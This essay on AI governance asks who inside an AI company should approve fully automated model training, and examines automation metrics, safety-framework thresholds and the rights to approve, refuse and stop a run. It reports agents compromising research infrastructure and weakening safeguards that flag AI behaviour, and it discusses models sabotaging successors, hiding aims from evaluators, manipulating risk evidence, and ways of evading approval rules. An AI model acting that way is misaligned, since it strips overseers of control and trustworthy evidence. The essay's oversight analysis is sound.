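# Who inside a company should have authority to approve fully automated model training

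## What is being approved, and who holds power inside an AI company

In fully automated model training, AI systems train a new AI model without any step requiring a human decision. They design the run, launch it, adjust it while it is under way and evaluate the resulting model. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports having trained a model this way. But both are handing more of the work to their own systems, quickly enough that someone inside one of these companies may soon have to decide whether to approve a fully automated run. The possible approvers include the chief executive, a safety officer, the board of directors and an independent trust. They differ in what they know, what they want and whom they answer to.

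People often call the same prospect recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. The term is too loose to base a rule on. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some companies use it for any contribution AI makes to improving a model, and others only for AI that does so with full autonomy. In the loose sense, RSI has been happening for years, since engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. It has not yet happened in the strict sense, which is the one used in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A single training run is a better thing to approve, because it has a start, a budget of computing power and a product.

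### One training run, step by step

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, and training sets their values. The model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks. Six choices shape the run, and as far as the two companies have disclosed, a person still makes or is responsible for each one.

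The first stage is design, which covers how large the model will be, how it will learn, and which experiments justify the plan. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI sorted the output of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) using a six-phase taxonomy that Ho (2026) proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* for the research group Epoch AI. The phases run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

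Anthropic has tried to measure how good Claude's judgement would be if it did get the choice. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's own next step 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But the staff had picked these moments because the researcher had room to do better. On 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the separate copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

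Then someone has to choose the data: the text that the model reads, and the tasks and scoring rules for reinforcement learning. The taxonomy groups datasets with code as things that researchers build, and humans now mostly review code rather than write it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. This creates a temptation to do less of it.

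Launch is the most clear-cut of the six decisions because it commits chips to the run. At OpenAI, people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

Who decides what becomes less clear once a run is under way. Runs crash, scores stall, and staff change settings along the way. Agents are already good at monitoring runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that they succeeded at this without human help 79% of the time, against 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Agents are starting to handle repairs too. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude had isolated the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. The engineer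 clearly decided to call Claude in, but it is harder to tell how much anyone decided after that. This matters because some changes to a live run also change the resulting model.

In evaluation, staff test what the new model can do and whether it is dangerous. People judge whether the results are good enough, but AI systems already do some of the grading in this kind of work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often its agents succeeded at research tasks, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's coding sessions. The last step is the decision to build the next model, which starts the sequence again.

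Training is fully automated when none of the six needs a person, so the process never has to wait for one. If agents do 99% of the labour but the chips stay idle until a named person agrees to the launch, the run is not fully automated. A run that an engineer monitors and may interrupt still counts as fully automated if it continues while the engineer is away. Approving such a run is the last human decision the process needs, so if the approver forgets to ask about something beforehand, nobody has to ask about it later.

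### How far automation has gone

Three stages describe the path to fully automated model training. In the first, assistance, people do the work and AI helps with parts of it, as in 2023, when engineers pasted code snippets from chatbots into their files. In the second, high-level supervision, a person sets the task and checks the outcome, while AI does most of the work in between. In the third, full automation, AI systems also set the tasks and accept the results, and people make no decisions.

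Human supervision can become very limited before it disappears. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, and people did little beyond choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so it is evidence about a well-defined problem with a clear score.

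The most quoted figure for everyday work is that Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, by a measure the company set out in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Fortune reports that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a human supervises. Five months earlier the share was 1%, according to GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* More than 90% of the work had reached at least a lower level, "AI collaborates", and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy, according to the journalist 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

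OpenAI instead measures how often agents complete the tasks that researchers delegate to them without needing help, grouping the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. Its second *Research acceleration* post, published in November 2026, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, in which case some of the rise reflects better choice of tasks.

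Anthropic's percentage is a share of the research work it measured, and OpenAI's covers only tasks that somebody thought worth delegating, so neither shows how close either company is to full automation. More importantly, both measure labour, whereas approval concerns decisions. A company could reach 95% on either measure and still have a person authorise every launch, or it could let a run go ahead unattended at 60% if the delegated work included the launch.

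METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow that range.

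Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of how well six models did real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its capability index. Full automation this winter therefore looks unlikely, but that is a poor reason to delay writing the rule, given a jump from 1% to 26% in five months. Waiting for an unmistakable signal is a problem because the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

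The companies do not describe the last stage as safe. Anthropic has told investors that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous design of successive frontier models (the most capable models of their time). OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with models that remain aligned (reliably act as people intend). It still aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Whoever signs a first approval at either company would be reversing its stated position and ought to be able to explain what had changed.

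### Why approval at release comes too late

Companies already approve or reject models at public release, but that is the wrong time to decide on fully automated training. A company can use a model internally, which people in the field call internal deployment, long before customers see it or without ever selling it. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output, for example, marks Mythos Preview twice, once when staff got access and again at release.

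People start to lose their understanding of the work during that internal period. About 30,000 agents were working at once at Anthropic in August, 杨 reports, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Automated monitors blocked roughly one in 47,000. That ratio doesn't measure how often the agents erred or did something dangerous. But people cannot read a billion decisions, so the checking is itself mostly automatic. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

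A model could also sabotage its successor. If training has left it with aims its developers did not intend, and it writes the data, code and tests for the next model, it could pass those aims on and hide them from the evaluators. Anthropic describes a version without deliberate sabotage, in which the rare misalignments of present models compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The known incidents are smaller, but they happened during a company's internal work, which a review at release does not control. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service on which training ran, brought it back with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In October it reported that two internal coding agents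 had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

The remaining danger is that AI development could outpace the safeguards. GovAI argues that because AI systems can run as many parallel copies, automating the research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers and compress years of progress into months or less. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume safety work will keep up, and Fortune (2026), reporting that admission, noted that many safety experts share the fear. For example, if a company needs three months to build and test safeguards for a model, and its agents produce a successor every month, the first model's safeguards are ready just as its third successor starts work.

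None of this shows that the danger is already acute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. A rule that delayed all internal use would also delay safety research, which relies on the same agents. In one week of July, about 12% of the computing behind Anthropic's AI-driven research went to safety, twice safety's share of the computing for its AI research as a whole. So the argument supports requiring approval before a fully automated run begins, but not for every agent an engineer starts. Which uses need approval depends partly on capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a company has promised stronger measures.

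### The people and bodies with a say

Researchers know a training run best. They plan the experiments, direct the agents and want the result, so a request to automate the whole run will normally start with them. The safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and designs the safeguards. Its members usually report to the same chief executive as the researchers, through one or two layers of management. The chief executive runs the company from day to day, allocates chips among projects, and appoints and dismisses senior staff, usually including the head of safety.

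The board of directors sits above the chief executive and is legally responsible for supervising the business. It can replace the chief executive, which is a large but clumsy power. Most directors have other jobs and meet only several times a year, so boards pass demanding subjects to small committees of their members, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Shareholders usually elect the directors, and a founder or parent organisation with enough votes to choose the board alone can have the final word without attending a meeting. Anthropic has added an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with powers over its board. Each company's published safety framework sets out an approval chain that includes some of these people, and the chains differ between companies.

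### Seven decision rights

Power over a decision comes in several forms, and a company can give each form to a different person, so asking who "decides" is too imprecise. Seven forms are worth distinguishing, and a school trip to the mountains illustrates all of them.

| Right | What the holder can do | On the school trip |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put a plan forward | A teacher asks to take the class hiking in April |
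| Advise | Give a view that others may reject | A colleague who knows the route suggests waiting until June |
| Approve | Give the yes without which nothing starts | The head teacher signs the form |
| Refuse | Block a plan that others want, also called a veto | The school's safety officer withholds clearance, and the head cannot override it |
| Reverse | Undo an approval after someone has given it | The school governors cancel the trip a week before it leaves |
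| Stop | Halt the activity while it is under way | The mountain guide turns the group round when a storm comes in |
| Be told | Receive the facts, with no power to block | Parents get the route and the time of return |

If one person can approve a training run and another can refuse it, the run needs the consent of both. The power to refuse is also different from the power to advise, because a chief executive can listen to advice and go ahead anyway. It is hard to tell from an organisation chart whether a safety team can hold back a training run or only write a memo objecting to it, but the difference becomes clear when the team disagrees with the chief executive.

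Reversing an approval differs from stopping a training run mainly in that there is time to call a meeting first. Training that AI systems run by themselves will mostly move too fast for that, so a board that meets each quarter might sensibly hold the power to reverse an approval but would be nearly useless as the holder of an emergency stop. The powers to refuse, reverse and stop are all worth little unless the people who hold them are told what is happening, because they cannot act on training they don't know about.

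The authority to stop training must also specify what it covers. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, and researchers described finding other uses for the chips. The authority to halt one run therefore does not by itself include control over what the company trains next on the same hardware.

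## Deciding when approval is required

An approval rule needs a trigger. A company could require approval once its models reach a certain level of ability, once its AI improves at a certain speed, or whenever staff plan to let AI systems carry out a training run alone. Companies' published safety frameworks mostly use ability and speed as triggers.

These triggers can apply at very different times. Because agents are cheap and work through the night, a company might hand whole runs to them even if they are mediocre researchers. Its training would then be fully automated, but a trigger based on ability would not apply.

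### What the companies have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is its frontier safety framework, which sets out which AI abilities require which safeguards. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, has two tests for automated research, and meeting either one crosses the threshold.

One test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. If the human staff cost $1 billion a year, the models would pass if they could do all the same work for no more than $5 billion a year.

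The other is a test of pace, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
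- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, still greater acceleration must seem likely.

OpenAI defined two levels of AI self-improvement, High and Critical, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind defined an acceleration level and an automation level in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The table lists these levels beside Anthropic's tests.

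| Company and level | What has to be true | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Ability |
| Anthropic, pace | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Ability |
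| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | An agent outperforms human research scientists | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this lasts for several months | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI in development has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Ability |

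Anthropic treats a twofold acceleration as dramatic, OpenAI uses a fivefold figure, and Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". Google DeepMind's automation level is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean one team or every team. None of these levels depends on whether a person still approves the launch of a run.

### Measuring what a model can do

Nobody can run the substitution test directly, because the research staff would have to stop working. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every few months, and the February 2026 report drew on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very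 unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

The result can also depend heavily on the choice of test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, an unreleased model that the company keeps for internal use. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out general skills that an internal research model didn't need. If that is right,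 the abilities that matter most for automated training can improve sharply while the general index hardly changes.

The substitution test is also all or nothing. Suppose models could do every research job at Anthropic except choosing which ideas to pursue. They would fail the test, but the company could still let them choose ideas, even if they chose badly, and train new models based on those ideas.

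### The arithmetic of a doubled rate

Anthropic explains the pace test with an example. In an ordinary year, a company might use 3 times as much computing power for training and make its methods 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using 9 times the computing power with the old methods. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one. The two 9-fold gains multiply, so the total is 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

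An acceleration factor of *a* raises the yearly 9 to the power *a*. A factor of 1.5 gives 27. A factor of 1.97, which became important in November, gives about 76, compared with 81 for a factor of 2. The difference in time is only about three days, since a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about 185 days at 1.97 times that pace and a little under 183 at twice that pace.

Doubling the rate of progress also requires much more than doubling productivity. If computing power still grows 3-fold in the example, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That is 3 × 3 × 3, so methods must improve at three times their old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a similar figure of about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Labour has to speed up even more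 than methods, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and faster thinking alone has a limited effect. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments similar weight, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up about 10 times, though this figure is very uncertain.

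In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. But if Cotra's reasoning is even roughly right, AI will be doing most of the research labour well before the pace test shows a doubling. A company that waited for that doubling before asking who approves automated runs might by then have settled the question by habit.

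### Anthropic's threshold, August to November 2026

Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The report described the company as of July 15, one week after the latest definition of the threshold took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its public conclusion that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

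METR read the private version and published its review on November 5. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what METR called the company's "early warning threshold" by July 15. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

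The missing 0.03 cannot settle the question, because nobody can measure the pace that finely. In the wider assessment that METR published the same day, Anthropic's capability index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the RSP's example, that interval corresponds to a yearly scale-up of between 27-fold and about 470-fold. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which models belong in the calculation.

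The baseline matters as well. METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was slow for Anthropic, and this may exaggerate the later rise. The RSP requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without much help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If so, some of that faster progress may belong in the baseline, and the company would have to progress even faster to double it.

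The test also depends on what caused the speedup. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the RSP does not count growth in headcount. Another described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Anthropic's staff reached no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that work was going around twice as fast as a year earlier, which therefore settles only part of the test. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

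Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which required a prospectus describing the company's risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner compared the three versions. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On November 2 it added that it had missed such an acceleration before and "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

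The warning and the determination were only 15 days apart. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of it from paperwork for investors.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, is dated one day before the determination. In it, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two documents can both be right, because the card assesses a single model while the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

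### Who can declare a crossing

Under the RSP, Anthropic itself determines whether it has crossed the threshold. This is partly unavoidable, because the company that builds the models holds the data. Unreleased models refute the argument that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that anyone who looks only at released models can still make that argument. METR found it especially useful to know the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which outsiders normally never learn.

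The evidence for the November determination is even harder for outsiders to examine, because the determination rests on expectations and Anthropic had METR leave out material that included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the RSP, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable motive here, and faster competitors could well make everyone less safe. But although Anthropic may be right about its threshold, no outsider can confirm it.

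Even the company building the models learns late that its pace has changed, because most of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, measurements that change only after the thing they measure has changed. Researchers find a better method, a training run uses it some time later, staff test the finished model, and it takes several such models to establish a trend. Review adds more delay. The public learned on November 5 that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July 15, 113 days earlier. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace makes progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

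Anthropic has removed some of the delay by allowing itself to "expect" a doubling as well as observe one. That was sensible, and the November determination depended on it. But a forecast is easier to skew in either direction than a measurement, so a chief executive who wanted to go ahead could forecast a slightly smaller increase.

Anthropic also revised the definition twice in 2026, after rewriting the whole policy in February. It described the April changes to the policy as mostly clarification, although those to this threshold included "some substantive changes". The July revision excluded cases in which progress stays level or slows down but would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, if good ideas became so scarce that progress would fall to a third of its old pace, and AI brought it back to where it was, AI would have tripled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold.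 This exclusion makes sense for Anthropic's stated purpose, which is to detect the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But it would leave a large gap in an approval rule, because agents could be running every stage of training at that company without its progress speeding up.

Mowshowitz expects that if a leading AI company's model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He would let companies relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a model is about to cross the threshold. Anthropic's conduct in November counts against the more cynical version of this prediction, because it declared a crossing when it could have cited the uncertainty in METR's figures as a reason not to. However, it has conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a third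 revision would not be surprising.

A more technical problem appeared in November. Several duties in the RSP apply only to "highly capable" models, which are models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. One is to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. But Anthropic reached the threshold because of its expected progress, and had just stated that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. On a literal reading of the RSP, the company has crossed the threshold but has no model that triggers the review. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it is "evaluating the implications", and it may well read its policy more broadly. An approval rule should not depend on a broad reading, and should state that when the company crosses the threshold, every large run it starts afterwards is treated as having crossed it too.

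It also matters who decides doubtful cases. If only the executives who want the run can declare that a threshold has been crossed, they will usually treat 1.97 as below a threshold of two. Someone with the same data and no stake in the launch should also be able to declare a crossing, and if the two sides disagree, the company should act as though the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October 2024, when it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to show that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. Companies' frameworks differ on who then approves the work.

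### OpenAI's Critical level

Delay is a bigger problem with OpenAI's Critical level. A post on the forum LessWrong argued in May 2026 that the level would be reached years too late. The version based on pace requires a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. If that means four months, a company would make 20 months' worth of 2024 progress before it could call the pace sustained. It would already have passed twofold and fourfold acceleration, where OpenAI's framework has no step based on pace. In Anthropic's example, where doubling the rate turns 9 into 81, a fivefold rate turns 9 into 59,049.

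Whether the delay lasts years depends on how quickly AI research speeds up. If research went from two to five times its old speed within a few months, the delay would be short, though what happened during it would be extraordinary.

OpenAI's framework partly answers the criticism. A company can also reach the Critical level through the ability of its agents, without waiting for a trend, and the High level comes earlier than either route. But the ability route requires an agent better than human research scientists, which is a demanding standard for this purpose. Managers will let agents run training once the results justify the cost, which could happen well before the agents outperform the company's best researchers. The High level comes early enough, but it describes a very good assistant, and a company can give one to every researcher while people still make all the decisions.

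### A trigger tied to the plan

The more serious problem with a pace threshold is that meeting it doesn't give anyone a specific training run to approve or refuse. This was the case when Anthropic determined on November 10 that it had met its threshold. Approval should instead be tied to plans to let AI systems carry out a training run, because each plan has a date, a budget and a sponsor, and people can reject it before the run starts.

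Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* is the first article in a programme on the subject at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. It discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and "which configurations call for stronger safeguards". The same model can be used in very different configurations, and a test of its abilities would not distinguish between them. In one, the model suggests changes to a training run and an engineer accepts or rejects each change. In another, it has its own budget of chips, starts the runs it judges worthwhile, and passes the results to a copy of itself for grading.

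A trigger based on the arrangement is also far easier to observe. Anthropic and METR spent months trying to establish whether progress had doubled, and neither could be sure. A company can more easily tell whether it has set its computing cluster to accept jobs that no person has approved. It can also tell beforehand, which largely removes the problem of lagging indicators.

Parts of this idea are already in the RSP. The relevant column of its table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". But these provisions lead to a report, which may come after the work has started. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months.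 If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. An approval rule would have to apply the same criteria before the research begins.

The company could base the rule on the six decisions in a training run, from the design to the choice to build a successor. For each large run, it would record who makes each decision. A plan that names no person for any of the six would need approval. The records would also expose the most likely route to full automation, in which a company removes one name at a time and no single removal seems important enough to discuss. The company should therefore at least notify whoever can refuse approval each time it removes a name.

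Suppose that agents do everything at a company except authorise launches, which a research director does by hand. Tired of doing this, the director proposes a standing permission for any run below a certain budget. The standing permission itself needs approval, even though it looks like an administrative convenience, because it removes the last human decision from every run under the limit.

The rule also needs a lower limit. Agents constantly train small models during ordinary experiments, and Anthropic's automated safety research in April would have been much slower if each one had needed approval. A sensible limit would exempt runs that produce models too weak to help build the next one, as long as the company also counts runs together. Otherwise agents could split a large project into a hundred small, exempt runs, perhaps without anyone intending to evade the rule.

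There are serious objections to relying on the plan alone. As METR argued in May, research can accelerate dangerously while people still make every formal decision. A rule that requires approval only for full automation would not apply in that case. Agents might also start work that no person planned. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure without anyone submitting a proposal, so a rule that applies only once someone submits one would not have covered the incident.

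Thresholds for ability and pace are therefore still worth having, but they should trigger closer checks. Once a company has crossed one, a team should have to demonstrate, not just assert, that people remain in charge of each large run, and the company should monitor for runs that nobody requested. Anthropic has itself suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, with less demanding safeguards. A staged arrangement like this could tolerate an uncertain estimate, because a figure of 1.97 would lead to closer checks and the decision would not depend on it alone.

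The easiest way to evade an approval requirement triggered by the plan is to keep a person in the process who decides nothing. An employee who clicks a button to approve 300 launches a day only nominally decides each one. The rule must therefore count a decision as human only if the run waits for the person's answer, the person has the evidence and enough time to read it, and a refusal stops the run. If a company's records show thousands of approvals, each given within seconds, and no refusals, the company should treat its training as already fully automated and seek the approval it skipped.

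## Who decides now under the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have all published safety frameworks, but none names a person who approves fully automated training specifically. OpenAI has come closest, with guidelines published in September 2026 that would give each of three senior people a veto over its frontier reinforcement learning runs, whether humans or agents carry them out. At the other companies, a request for approval would have to go through a procedure meant for other decisions, usually whether to release a model.

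The gap is easy to miss because the frameworks do discuss responsibility. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features they share, but describes it as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. A company can have extensive oversight without having decided who must approve a training run.

To see how the companies differ, suppose a research director at each one asks for permission to let agents design, launch, adjust and evaluate next month's frontier run without a person making any decisions along the way.

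### Anthropic

At Anthropic the request would probably go first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or RSO, the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. Under the policy, the RSO's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". The RSO also interprets the policy, and so in effect decides which decisions are "relevant" and need the RSO's approval. One officer might insist on seeing the director's plan before launch, while another might treat it as ordinary research.

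The more formal procedure is for Risk Reports. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues comment on it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks some trusted outsiders for their views. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They promptly send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

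So the board and the trust normally hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. Their consent is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose. They do receive the internal comments, which helps board members and trustees see whether the staff objected. Anthropic also briefs the trust regularly on its plans, including model training, so the trustees might learn about the director's request in advance, but they would still have no power under this procedure to block it.

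The policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. Since the decision belongs to both of them, either can presumably block approval by not agreeing. But the governance rules don't call this a veto, and they describe the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". They also don't specify whether the chief executive could overrule a reluctant RSO, or appoint a new one and ask again.

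It is also unclear how a Risk Report would apply to a particular run. A report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models on a given date and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. In it, the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The director's run might be one of the plans that the executives approve together with the report, or the director might only think of it a week after they approve them.

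Months could pass between a decision and the report that covers it. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on January 10 and starts using a new internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research on January 20. The next report may not appear until July 10. That report must cover the model if it is still being used that way. It must also discuss how the company made the January decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what has happened since. The model could have had five successors by then, at a rate of one a month.

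Anthropic might have to publish something sooner under its 30-day rule for internal models that pose significantly greater risks. But the 30 days start when the company determines that a model poses such risks, and by then the research may already have started. Anthropic does report on internal models, as it did with the unreleased Model 2 in the August 2026 report. Having to explain a decision later is also a reason to make it carefully. However, a review in July cannot remove a hidden flaw that the January model has already passed to its successors.

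Anthropic's advice to the industry raises a further doubt about this procedure. The company recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, developers restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with their models. Anthropic has not committed to following this advice if its competitors do not. The advice also concerns secret misuse, whereas the chief executive approves a Risk Report in full view of colleagues. Even so, a company that wants technical protection against its chief executive has a reason to require consent from someone outside management for the most consequential training runs.

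According to the same passage, AI systems may by this stage be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and they might manipulate the evidence. The two executives could then be relying on a report that the models under assessment helped write. The procedure has no separate step to check for this, although the people commenting on the draft could raise it.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

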